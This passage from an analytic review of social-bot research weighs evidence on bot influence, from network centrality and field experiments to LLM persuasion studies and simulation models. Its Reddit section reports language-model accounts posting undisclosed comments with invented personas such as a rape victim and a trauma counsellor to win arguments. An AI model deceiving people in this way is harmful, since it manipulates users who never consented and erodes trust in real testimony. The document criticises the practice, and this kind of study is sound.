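Here xᵢ is the account's score, aᵢⱼ is the strength of its tie to account j, and λ is a constant that scales the scores. An account with three well-connected neighbours can therefore outrank one with thirty poorly connected ones.

Each value in the next table is the average for a role divided by the average for "general" bots (those that were neither news nor bridging bots) from the same place. A value of 1 means the two averages are equal.

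| Role and stated location | Total degree | Eigenvector | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, United States | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| News, China | 1.4 | 0.97 | 0 |
| News, elsewhere | 2.7 | 0.24 | 5.0 |
| Bridging, United States | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bridging, China | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Bridging, elsewhere | 1.5 | 0.01 | 2.2 |

News bots had more ties than general bots in every group, but outside the Chinese group those ties were to less well-connected accounts. News bots interacted with many ordinary users in many places, as one would expect of accounts that post headlines, so they were not at the edge of the network.

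The bridging bots sat between the American and Chinese clusters, as their definition requires, but were seldom important links. Their betweenness should be high if information had to pass through them to get from one cluster to the other, but for accounts in the United States it was about a fiftieth of that of general bots. Ng and Carley conclude that bridging bots from the United States and China had little influence on the network. The bridging bots' share of posts is unclear because the paper gives the same number of tweets, 2,570, for all three locations.

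A few accounts could be responsible for many of the differences between these averages, because most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. Ng and Carley also removed every tie with fewer than ten interactions before analysing the network. News bots averaged about two tweets each, so this filter may have excluded most of them and left only the most successful. Degree counts ties in both directions, so a bot that tags fifty strangers gains as much degree as one that fifty strangers repost.

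Cyborgs look more influential. In coronavirus data from 2020 and 2021, Ng found that many of them were near the centre of the network, with high degree and betweenness, and that they stayed active significantly longer than ordinary bots. Ng suggests that switching between human and automated posting helps these accounts survive.

The way Ng identifies cyborgs could produce the same result. An account counts as a cyborg only after its label has changed more than three times, which takes a while. A bot that the platform removes in its second week has almost no chance of qualifying, so the cyborg group consists of accounts that had already survived. Accounts that last longer also have more time to gather ties, which raises their degree. A fairer test would classify all the accounts by their behaviour in January, keep only those still active on 1 February, and compare how long the cyborgs and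 other bots last from that date.

The centrality finding is more believable than the survival finding, because many cyborgs belong to activists and public figures. But such people might be just as central without automation.

### Ranking and paid engagement

A role's reach also depends on what the platform's ranking algorithm promotes, and Ng predicts the effect for nearly every role. Amplifiers should benefit because a burst of reposts looks like popularity, and conversational bots because long exchanges appear prominently in comment threads. Platforms favour fresh material, which helps bots that write original posts. News bots may get less reach because they don't write their headlines to provoke reactions, and a correction may reach few people if it is posted after the falsehood has gone viral.

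These predictions are reasonable, but Ng offers no data on views to support them. A platform could also demote repetitive accounts.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares how visible the same accounts were in different feeds on Twitter before it became X. This isolates the effect of ranking better than comparing different accounts. The study found that right-leaning accounts tended to post more agitating content, particularly if they had Twitter Blue, the paid subscription that came with a badge. If such accounts got more views than others, the reason could be the badge, the ranking algorithm or the content.

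Paid engagement complicates the measurement further. Suppose a platform shows each new post to 500 people, then to another 10,000 if it gets at least 25 likes. A post with 10 genuine likes stops at 500 views. If its owner buys 15 more likes, it reaches 10,500. The extra views are real, but an analyst who sees only the totals will conclude that the post was popular. If the platform recognises the bought likes and ignores them, the purchase raises only the like count.

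Some operators buy views, as Russian operators did when they used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated videos. A view count can then rise by thousands without any more people seeing the video. Paying to reach real people doesn't guarantee many followers. The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that Meta exposed, spent about $16 on advertising per follower.

### What outsiders can see

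The diffusion studies described here used reposts, replies and mentions because Twitter made those available. None measured views, so people who read a post without reacting don't appear in the data. X now displays a view count on posts, but it doesn't show how many views came from people, how many came from the same person, or whether the post reached them through the ranking algorithm, a follower's repost or an advertisement.

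Even data on posts have become expensive. Ng and Carley estimate that collecting their 5 billion tweets again through X's $5,000-a-month plan would take 5,000 months and cost $25 million. Researchers could collect a much smaller sample, but it may miss most of the reposts that connect accounts to each other.

Platforms have data on which accounts saw which posts, but their recent disclosures include little of it. X, for example, gave no figures for the reach of the Chinese bot farm. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents nevertheless lists the case as one that harmed communities (*Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X*, 2026). Nobody can assess that harm from the number of accounts.

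Meta's 2026 report is more helpful because it gives follower counts for the networks it removed. But many followers may never have seen a given post, and people who don't follow an account can see its posts through recommendations.

Comparing roles properly would require a platform to publish, for each role, how many different people saw its posts, how often each person saw them, and how many then reposted them. Until one does, the best measure available to outsiders is usually human reposts, counted after subtracting those by suspected bots and by accounts in the same coordinated group. If a network's posts received 500 reposts and 430 came from its own accounts, at most 70 came from anyone else. That count leaves out people who read the posts without reposting them, but it is much closer to the network's reach than 500.

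## Testing whether bots change what people think or do

To show that a bot had an effect, an analyst has to estimate what its audience would have thought or done without it. The analyst can't get that estimate from counts of views and reposts, because a post can reach a million people without changing any of their minds.

### Why an audience is not an effect

Suppose 1,000 people live in the town where Tom, the invented harbour pilot, spread his rumour about the dam. Before he posts anything, 200 distrust the local officials and 800 trust them. People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so 160 of the distrustful residents follow Tom but only 40 of the trusting ones do. A month later, a survey finds that 80% of Tom's followers distrust the officials, compared with 5% of everyone else. This difference makes Tom look persuasive, even though he has changed nobody's mind.

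Operators add to the problem when they aim their bots at people who are likely to agree. Surveying the same people before and after helps, because the analyst can compare residents who started with the same opinion. But someone who is already losing faith in the officials may follow Tom for that reason, and the analyst will attribute to Tom a change that would have happened anyway.

Random assignment solves this. If a coin toss decides who sees the bot, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the analyst can subtract:

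effect = average outcome with the bot − average outcome without it

### Accounts that changed sides on vaccines

Ng and Carley (2021), in *Pro or Anti?*, looked for influence in exposure data. They collected more than 1.3 million tweets about coronavirus vaccines, posted by 679,235 accounts from April 2020 to March 2021, and labelled each tweet as for or against vaccination. They counted an account as having "flipped" if its first and last tweets took opposite sides, and reported that about 1% of accounts did.

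They then compared the neighbours of accounts that flipped with those of accounts that didn't. A neighbour is an account within two steps in the network of replies, mentions and reposts.

| Average share of neighbours that were | Accounts that flipped | Accounts that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| On the opposite side | 40.9% | 19.6% |
| Using hashtags in step with other accounts | 3.9% | 3.0% |
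| Both in step and on the opposite side | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Bots were no more common around accounts that switched sides than around those that didn't. Opponents were twice as common, which Ng and Carley interpret as peer pressure. Ng's thesis goes further and presents the study as a measure of the impact of coordination.

Peer pressure may well be part of the explanation, but someone who changed their mind after talking to a doctor would also start replying to people on the other side. The published method could count those people as neighbours, because it doesn't restrict neighbours to those an account had before it changed sides. The two rows about coordination also differ by less than one percentage point.

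Ng and Carley's model predicts which accounts will flip, with a score of 86%, but predicting a flip doesn't show what caused it. The most important variable in their analysis was the number of tweets an account had posted, perhaps because busier accounts had longer records in which to change.

The flips also probably included few changes of mind. The labels come from hashtags, starting from lists the researchers compiled by hand. The anti-vaccine lists include #VaccineHesitancy, which health workers use when they discuss the problem, and #NovavaxVaccine, which is the name of a vaccine. Accounts averaged about two tweets each, so one misread hashtag could make an account flip.

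Even correct stance labels can mislead, because a user who switches sides may switch back. *To be a pro-vax or not, the COVID-19 vaccine conundrum on Twitter* (2023) found that many active users who had posted both for and against vaccines switched repeatedly. It found no users who posted against vaccines for a while, then switched and stayed in favour.

Many of the accounts that changed stance were bots, which have no opinions of their own. Ng and Carley put the share at 53.7% in one place and 45.2% in another. One bot repeated several anti-vaccine messages and then began repeating pro-vaccine ones, presumably because somebody gave it new material. A study of persuasion should remove such accounts first. *Winds of Change* (2021), a similar study of vaccine opinions, ran a bot detector, which flagged 68 users, before examining 674 people who had changed their stance.

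The overall rate is uncertain too. Ng and Carley report that 6.6% of bots and 2.7% of other accounts flipped. Since bots were 32% of the accounts, this implies an overall rate of 3.9%, about four times the 1% they report.

They also found that 61.2% of the flips were from pro-vaccine to anti-vaccine and took this as a sign of slight success for the anti-vaccine movement. But about 90% of accounts were initially pro-vaccine. If 1% of accounts flipped, then about 0.7% of pro-vaccine accounts changed sides, compared with about 4% of anti-vaccine accounts. Anti-vaccine accounts were therefore nearly six times as likely to flip, so the result is poor evidence of success for that movement.

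### Friend suggestions and hashtags

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers control the bot. Small actions, such as writing to a stranger or passing on a hashtag, are the easiest to change.

*People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that began by accident. The researchers were using a program to collect data from aNobii, a social network for readers, through an account called *lajello*, which had an empty profile. The program visited every user's page about twice a month. In July 2010 the site started letting users see who had visited their pages, and people began writing to *lajello*.

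By the end, 1,263 users had left the bot 2,435 public messages. Only one account on the site, a well-known writer's, had received messages from more people. When the researchers paused the bot's visits for several months, the messages almost stopped, and they resumed when the visits did. This is good evidence that the visits caused the messages, even without a control group. The experiment also shows that a bot can become popular without a persona, at least on a small site where a visit from a stranger was unusual.

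The researchers then tested whether lajello could influence anyone. In November 2011 it sent about 3,000 suggestions, each naming another user the recipient might add as a contact. About 188 people followed its advice, which is 6% of the suggestions sent. The researchers report a rate of 52% because they count only the 361 users who added any contact in the next 36 hours.

Even 6% may be too high as a measure of influence. For many recipients, a program suggested people they were likely to befriend, and some would have done so anyway. Aiello and colleagues sent every suggestion they prepared, so they had no comparison group to show how many. The random suggestions are more informative, since few people befriend a randomly chosen stranger unprompted. These produced 11% of the successes, or roughly 20 new contacts from about 1,200 suggestions. The bot probably caused most of those, but that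 success rate is below 2%, far lower than 52%. The site suspended the account soon afterwards, which may have reduced the total.

*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment with bots that worked as a group. The 39 Twitter bots posed as people in the San Francisco area and had about 25,000 followers in total. In late 2014 they introduced eight hashtags, including one that encouraged flu vaccination and one that spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in town.

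The researchers wanted to know whether people respond to the number of times they see a message or to the number of different accounts that send it. In the first case, called *simple contagion*, every tweet has the same independent chance of success:

P(repost) = 1 − (1 − ρq)ᴺ

N is the number of tweets sent to a user, q is the chance that the user sees each one, and ρ is the chance that seeing it leads to a repost. If ρq is 1%, four tweets give a 3.9% chance of a repost, whether they come from one bot or four. In the second case, *complex contagion*, the chance of a repost depends on how many different accounts the user has seen sharing the hashtag, and rises sharply around some threshold.

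The complex contagion model fitted the data better for every value of q the researchers tried, though only slightly better when q was below 0.1. Four bots posting once each should therefore get more reposts than one bot posting four times. This supports the worry that coordinated accounts can create a false consensus.

But Mønsted and colleagues did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed, and someone who follows six strangers may also repost more freely. They also measured reposting, and a person can repost a hashtag about photoshopping celebrities onto turkeys without changing any beliefs.

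### Rebukes and opposing views

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tried to reduce racist harassment on Twitter. The subjects were 242 white men who had used a racist slur against another user and regularly posted offensive language. Some were left alone, and the rest each received one public reply from a stranger, reminding them that such language hurts real people.

The stranger's profile showed a cartoon of either a white man or a black man, and the account had either at most 10 followers or more than 500. Munger calls these accounts bots but says he tweeted the rebukes himself, so they were closer to sockpuppets. The results are still relevant to bots because a program could easily send the same sentence.

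Only the white accounts with many followers had a clear effect. The men they rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group over the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. All four kinds of account sent the same message, so the persona seems to have mattered as much as the role.

Each group had only 44 to 51 men. The other three treatments also reduced use of the slur, but by amounts too small to distinguish from chance, which doesn't show that they had no effect. Munger counted men whose accounts had disappeared or gone private as having stopped using the slur. The more cautious assumption that they kept using it as before gave similar but slightly smaller effects.

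Among the 84 men who showed their name or face, those rebuked by a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week than those who weren't rebuked. With so few men in each group, this could be due to chance, but it is worth testing for before a similar campaign. The experiment measured only what the men wrote, so any who used the slur less may have held the same views and expressed them more carefully.

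In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) used surveys to measure the opinions of 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without revealing what it would post. Each bot was an amplifier that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side.

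Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who didn't. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. The bots persuaded neither party, and the one offered to Republicans may have moved them slightly further from the views it shared.

Readers may come across a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every question about the bot's posts correctly. It comes from a standard adjustment for people who receive an offer but don't take it up:

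effect on those who complied = effect of the offer / share who complied

The 0.60 estimate is valid only if the offer to follow the bot affected no one but the Republicans who answered every question. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer, 181 followed the bot throughout, but only 53 of them answered every question. It is hard to believe that the other 128 followers were completely unaffected, so the estimate for all 181, an increase of 0.19 points, is safer.

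The contrast between the parties is also uncertain, because a rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference between their shifts just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bail and colleagues add that they couldn't identify why Republicans moved. They might have been reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more of the other party's leaders, who are more partisan than its voters. People who weren't paid to follow the bot might have unfollowed it.

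### The Russian accounts of 2016

No experiment assigned Americans to see Russian propaganda in 2016, so researchers have to rely on exposure data. The best study is Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. It used a survey that nearly 1,500 Americans answered in April 2016, in October and again after the election. The respondents shared their Twitter names, so the researchers could work out which Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds.

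About 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is good evidence against a large average effect. The researchers knew what people thought beforehand, so they avoided the simplest version of the mistake about Tom's followers. A large effect is also less plausible because exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and most of the people who saw the posts already supported the candidate the campaign favoured.

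A small effect is much harder to rule out. If half of 1,500 people saw the posts and half didn't, a simple comparison of how they voted would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Using their earlier answers narrows that margin, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were each decided by less than one point. The most heavily exposed 1% of such a sample is about 15 people, too few to learn much from about those who saw the most posts.

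The study also covers only one platform and one kind of outcome. Russia's campaign also used Facebook and Instagram, and its operatives hacked and leaked Democratic emails. In *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, Eady warns against concluding that the rest of the campaign had no impact on the election or on Americans' faith in it. People ran many of the Russian accounts by hand, so the result is evidence about covert political personas in general, whether people or software run them.

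### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told its members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People on this subreddit post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta".

Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted comments written by language models without disclosing that AI ran the accounts. The 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, or one for every thirteen, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

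Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. The moderators' examples included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The programmer Simon Willison quotes planned instructions that prohibited the model from lying about facts and real events but allowed it to make up a persona with past experiences. This distinction is strange because a survivor's testimony is one of the facts in an argument about sexual violence.

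The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) attracted attention mostly for comparing AI comments with human ones. Its results suggested that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The bots earned deltas from real users, who had no reason to please the researchers. That is better evidence than a simulation or a test of whether text sounds human. The finding that bots earned deltas at three to six times the average human rate is much less informative, because that average includes many comments that make little effort to persuade. If 80 of every 100 human comments are quick remarks, of which 1% earn a delta, and 20 are careful arguments, of which 12% do, the average is 3.2%. A bot that succeeds 10% of the time would be about three times as persuasive as the average comment but less persuasive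 than the careful arguments.

Success rates also depend on timing and competition. If a post attracts thirty replies and its author awards one delta, only about 3% of the replies succeed, however good they are. A bot that always replies early, or chooses posts with few other replies, has an advantage unrelated to its arguments. A fair test would randomly assign each post to a bot or a capable person, and have both reply equally soon after posts appear and at similar length.

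The invented identities also make the comparison with human commenters harder to interpret. The model wrote as a trauma counsellor in one thread and as a rape victim in another, which an honest person couldn't do. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the model's arguments and its false identities, and a person who lied in the same way might also have done well.

A delta shows only that someone said at the time that their view had changed. They may have changed their mind about just one detail or awarded the delta out of politeness, and they may later have returned to their old opinion. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also volunteered to hear objections, which makes them unusual among social media users.

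The moderators complained to the university, which at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights at minimal risk. Its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers, who had left their names off the draft, abandoned publication after the backlash. When NPR covered the case in *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025), the central complaint was still that nobody had asked the users' permission.

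Munger's subjects hadn't consented either, and he never told them about the experiment, citing the danger of revealing a researcher's identity to known harassers. The ethics board at New York University approved this because a rebuke from a stranger is a normal part of using Twitter. The Zurich case is harder to defend because its subjects had done nothing wrong, its accounts told elaborate lies about painful topics, and the community existed for sincere argument.

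### From a paid conversation to a feed

Most of the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from studies of people who agreed to talk to it. In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 76,977 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and prompting it with a strategy did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

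In a second set of experiments, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had voters in real elections talk to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Political advertisements usually have much smaller effects.

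*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to everyday use by having 200 people read arguments or chat in Hebrew over Telegram. Participants changed their opinions by similar amounts whether a person or a model was arguing. This result is more modest than the three- to sixfold advantage reported on Reddit, and probably more realistic, although 200 people are too few to detect a small difference.

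None of these figures applies directly to Tom, because participants in an experiment have agreed to spend several minutes on the subject and are usually paid. A resident scrolling past Tom's comment may look at it for two seconds. Suppose a full conversation with Tom moves people by 10 points, but only one in 200 of those who see his comments replies. If the rest are unaffected, the average effect on his audience is 0.05 points.

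Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Most people in a feed see only the written message, often next to someone else's objection. Participants also answer the survey straight after the conversation, when its effect is strongest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, but the participants had paid attention to the conversation in the first place.

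A feed might be more persuasive than an experiment for several reasons. Tom can talk to the same neighbours for months, and ten accounts can support him. Participants who know they are talking to an AI that has been told to argue may be on their guard. Tom's neighbours have no reason to be, because they believe he is a local man who knows the water.

A field trial could measure the difference. A platform could recruit volunteers who agree that their feeds may include automated accounts for three months, then randomly vary how many persuasive bots each volunteer encounters. A separate organisation would survey their opinions before, during and after the trial. Knowing that bots might be present would make volunteers more suspicious, so the trial would probably understate the effect of undisclosed bots. But it would include the scrolling, distraction and competing replies that laboratory conversations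 leave out.

### Effects other than persuasion

Bots can do harm without changing anyone's opinion on the disputed question, possibly by changing what people think *others* believe. A resident who sees ten accounts repeat Tom's claim that the dam has cracked may remain sure that it is sound but conclude that half the town disagrees. Mønsted and colleagues' finding that the number of sources matters is consistent with this, but they didn't ask users what they thought other people believed. An experiment could show the claim to one group from a single account and to another from ten, then ask everyone whether the dam has cracked and how many of their neighbours think it has.

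People who feel outnumbered may also stop speaking. Suppose 100 residents know the rumour is false and 40 of them would normally say so. If Tom's insults discourage 15 of those 40, an opinion survey will show no change, but the number of people publicly contradicting him falls from 40 to 25. An analyst would have to measure who posts as well as what people think. Munger's experiment gives some reason to take this seriously, since it showed that one reply from a stranger can change what people are willing to write for a month. That change was welcome, but someone could use similar pressure against victims of abuse.

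Simulations suggest that a fairly small number of bots could tip a network in this way, though the result depends on how the simulated people respond to pressure.

A third effect is distrust of real people, which bots can cause even if nobody believes their arguments. People already mistake one another for bots, as La Gatta and colleagues' participants often did, and learning that bots are common could make them do so more often. On r/changemyview, a survivor of sexual violence who describes what happened may now have to convince readers that she is not a bot.

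The aNobii bot had social effects that its makers didn't intend. Some users were frightened that a stranger with an empty profile kept looking at their pages. After the bot sent its suggestions, 102 people joined a group to defend it and 72 joined one to object. The dispute followed an existing social division. Of the ties among members of the two groups, 74% were within the same group, compared with 52% when the researchers shuffled the ties at random. Several users also made empty profiles and silently visited people's pages to become popular.

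### The evidence by role

The confidence ratings below apply to the setting in which the researchers tested each role, unless the table states otherwise.

| Role | Best evidence | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying the other party's views | Bail and colleagues: random offer to follow a bot | Republicans 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale; no clear change among Democrats | Moderate that the bots did not persuade; low that they backfire in general |
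| Spreading hashtags as a group | Mønsted and colleagues: 39 bots with about 25,000 followers | More reposts when several accounts share a hashtag | Moderate for reposting; no evidence on belief |
| Rebuking abuse | Munger: 242 men, randomly assigned | 0.26 fewer slurs a day in the first week from one of four personas; no clear effect after two months | Low to moderate, because the groups were small |
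| Visiting profiles | Aiello and colleagues: visits stopped and restarted | Messages from 1,263 users | High for attention on a small site |
| Suggesting contacts | Aiello and colleagues: about 3,000 suggestions | Users followed about 6%, including some contacts they would have added anyway | Low |
| Arguing in a public forum | *Can AI Change Your View?*: 1,783 comments on Reddit | 137 deltas | Moderate that some users changed their view; low that AI beats capable people |
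| Arguing in a conversation people agreed to | Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Often several points on a 100-point scale | High for the conversation; low for a feed |
| Posing as citizens during an election | Eady and colleagues: survey linked to Twitter exposure | No detectable change in attitudes or voting | Moderate against a large average effect; low on small or indirect ones |
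| Announcing, reporting news or bridging groups | None of these studies isolates the role | Unknown | None |

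## What simulations of bot roles can show

Researchers have tested bots on real users in small field experiments, such as the Reddit study *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026). But no platform lets them fill one community with conspiracy bots, add correcting bots to another and compare the two. Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues (2026) object in *BotVerse* that releasing malicious bots among unsuspecting users would mean deceiving them and interacting with them without their consent. Researchers who want to study whole communities therefore simulate them in software.

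Such a model consists of agents that stand for people or bots, a network that determines who can reach whom, and rules for acting and changing belief. In a model of the earthquake town, for example, Tom might post twice in each step, each neighbour might have an 80% chance of passing a post on, and a neighbour might start to believe the rumour after seeing a certain number of posts. The software applies the rules step by step. The researchers then change one thing, such as the number of correcting bots, and run the model again. The results show what would happen if the rules were right, which the simulation itself can't establish.

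### A minority that overturns a consensus

The first model in Ng's thesis comes from *Simulation of Stance Perturbations* (Carragher, Ng and Carley, 2023). It has 10 to 150 agents, each with a stance from −1 to 1, and all start at 1. The researchers turn some agents into dissenters, or "confederates", who try to pull the others towards −1. Agents give less weight to those they disagree with, so a dissenter that is losing influence moderates its stance until its influence recovers. When dissenters made up more than 20–25% of the network, the average stance of the other agents shifted rapidly towards theirs.

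The published rule for an ordinary agent *i* is

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − aᵢ) yᵢ(1)

Here yᵢ(t) is the agent's stance at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j, and aᵢ is its susceptibility, which averages 0.1. The last term pulls the agent back towards its original stance.

Suppose dissenters at −1 have a quarter of the weight and agents at 1 have the rest. The weighted average is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent's new stance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. If everyone who influenced the agent were at −1, its stance would be 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. As long as the weights add up to one, this agent's stance cannot fall below 0.8, however long the simulation runs.

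Any tipping would therefore have to come from changes in the weights, which follow a second rule:

wᵢⱼ(t + 1) = 0.01 yᵢ(t) yⱼ(t) + 0.99 wᵢⱼ(t)

Carragher and colleagues describe each agent's weights as normalised to add up to one, but this formula doesn't keep the total at one. In a network of 80 agents who all agree, an agent's total weight rises from 1 to 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 = 1.79 in a single step. With larger totals, the floor of 0.8 no longer holds.

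But the growth in weights favours the majority. The formula adds 0.01 to the weight between two agents with opinion 1 and subtracts 0.01 from the weight between an agent with opinion 1 and a dissenter with opinion −1. Once that weight is negative, the dissenter pushes the agent back towards 1. A dissenter could agree with everyone for a while to gain weight and then switch, but the more numerous ordinary agents would gain weight at the same time.

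Carragher and colleagues also write that they multiply susceptibility by 0.001. Taken literally, this would keep an average agent in an 80-agent network above 0.99 even after its weights had reached their maximum.

The printed equations therefore don't explain the reported tipping point. The software may have used each agent's previous stance in the last term instead of its initial stance. An agent could then drift all the way to −1, which would fit the paper's description of agents being "incrementally nudged". Confirming this would require checking the code.

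Even if the software worked as intended, the 20–25% figure comes from only five networks of 80 agents, with the most influential agents as dissenters. The researchers tested shares of dissenters in steps of five percentage points, so the range is one step wide. Ng writes that the figure held for every way of choosing the dissenters, but the original paper reports it only for the most influential agents. The thesis also describes the networks as small-world, but the original study used scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many ties. Dissenters at the hubs have an unusual advantage. The researchers also found that larger networks were harder to shift, so the figure may not apply to a platform with millions of users.

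Carragher and colleagues note that their result matches an experiment in which a new convention needed about 25% of users, but they also cite a simulation in which well-placed bots making up 2–4% of users were enough. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), published estimates of the necessary minority range from 3.5% to 40%. Matching one of these estimates is weak support, because almost any result would match at least one.

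### Conspiracy bots against useful bots

The second model, from *BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026; unrelated to the BotSim-24 dataset), has three kinds of bot. It places 1,000 simulated humans in a network with bots that spread conspiracy theories, then adds either correcting bots, which turn false material they receive into accurate material, or "good bots", which post accurate material of their own.

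In each step, every human has a 40% chance of producing one item, and a bot that posts has the same chance of producing two. Humans have an 80% chance of reading each item they receive, and agents have an 80% chance of passing on each item they have selected. A human who has read enough false items becomes a believer. Ng and Carley ran 245 combinations of settings 15 times each, for a total of 3,675 runs. The table shows the experiments that varied one kind of bot.

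| Bots present | Conspiracy bots per 100 humans | Average steps until most humans believe | Average steps until all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy bots only | 10 to 100 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| With correcting bots | 20 | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| With good bots | 20 | 18.5, but no majority at a ratio of 1.6 or more | 27.1 |

The first row isn't a fair baseline for the others because it averages runs with up to five times as many conspiracy bots. The difference between correcting bots and good bots is small compared with the variation between runs, except that believers never became a majority when there were enough good bots.

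It is unclear how many good bots are "enough" because the paper describes the ratio in two ways. The text defines it as good bots per conspiracy bot, so 200 conspiracy bots would require 320 good ones. The table of experiments labels it as a proportion of humans, which would require 1,600.

Ng and Carley conclude that useful bots prevent everyone from coming to believe the conspiracy, but their experiments gave conflicting results for correcting bots. When they held conspiracy bots at 20 per 100 humans, everyone eventually became a believer. When they varied the numbers of both kinds of bot, this never happened within the 100-step limit, although some of the settings were apparently the same in both experiments.

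The paper also reports that good bots are 7% more resource-effective. This figure seems to come from comparing the longest delays on two fitted curves, 20.1 steps for good bots and 18.8 for correcting bots. The printed equation for correcting bots gives 18.8, but the one for good bots gives about 472 steps at the settings where the paper reports 20.1, so that equation must contain an error.

### Results that follow from the assumptions

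In BotSim, believers pass on only false material, while everyone else passes on both false and accurate material. If a user receives ten accurate items and ten false ones, she passes on about eight of each before she converts. Afterwards, she still passes on eight false items but no accurate ones. Each conversion therefore reduces the supply of accurate material but not of false material, which makes a believing majority very hard to reverse.

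Ng and Carley see validation in the fact that the majority never reverses, because this matches research showing that belief in one conspiracy theory predicts belief in others. But they also used that research to justify the rule that believers share only false material, so the model reproduces an assumption and doesn't provide independent evidence for it. The studies they cite for that rule found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs share less varied material, which is a much weaker claim than that they share nothing accurate.

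The number of exposures needed for conversion is just as important. It is set at 72, the midpoint of a published range from 4.94 to 138.59. A majority forms after 13.5 steps, so a typical human reads about five false items per step and would convert almost immediately if the threshold were five. The range also describes how many exposures people need to form a stable opinion, including the opinion that the conspiracy theory is nonsense.

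The count is cumulative and the published rules include no forgetting, so a steady supply of false posts will eventually bring anyone's count to 72. This helps explain why even the smallest number of conspiracy bots converted everyone. Ng and Carley tried thresholds from 10 to 100 and found that raising it stopped helping beyond 74. But they tested only multiples of ten, so they could not have located the turning point that precisely.

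*Cognitive cascades* (2021) criticises simple threshold rules because they ignore what a person already believes. In its alternative model, a message far from someone's existing view has little effect, however often they see it. *Cognitive cascades* explicitly declines to offer policy recommendations without fitting the model to a particular case.

The advantage of good bots also follows largely from the simulation's rules, which let them add new accurate items but let correcting bots change only the false items that reach them. This is a reasonable argument for posting accurate information early, but the simulation adds little support for it because simulated humans read a health agency's slogan as readily as a rumour.

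Other models give different ratios. In *Controlling the Misinformation Diffusion in Social Media* (2024), equal numbers of fact-checking bots and bots spreading a belief could leave the network better off than having no bots. In *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), bots supporting minority views needed to outnumber those supporting the majority view by about four to one to have equal influence. In *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots* (2025), Qiao and colleagues found that more correcting bots made the number of believers fall faster at first, but the results for different numbers of bots later converged. The models were built to answer somewhat different questions, so the ratios don't strictly contradict one another, but they are a reason not to treat 1.6 as a general requirement.

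### Language models as the people

Fixed rules can't represent what a post says or how a reader might argue with it, so many researchers now use language models to simulate people instead. Orlando and colleagues did this in their simulated campaign, but most such studies test changes to a platform rather than bot roles.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users personas based on an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow one another. The users split into partisan groups, and the most popular 10% gained 75–80% of all followers. The researchers then tried six remedies, one of which was to show posts from unfollowed accounts in chronological order. This spread attention more evenly but also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. The researchers aimed to reproduce general patterns and deliberately did not match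 the model to a real platform's figures.

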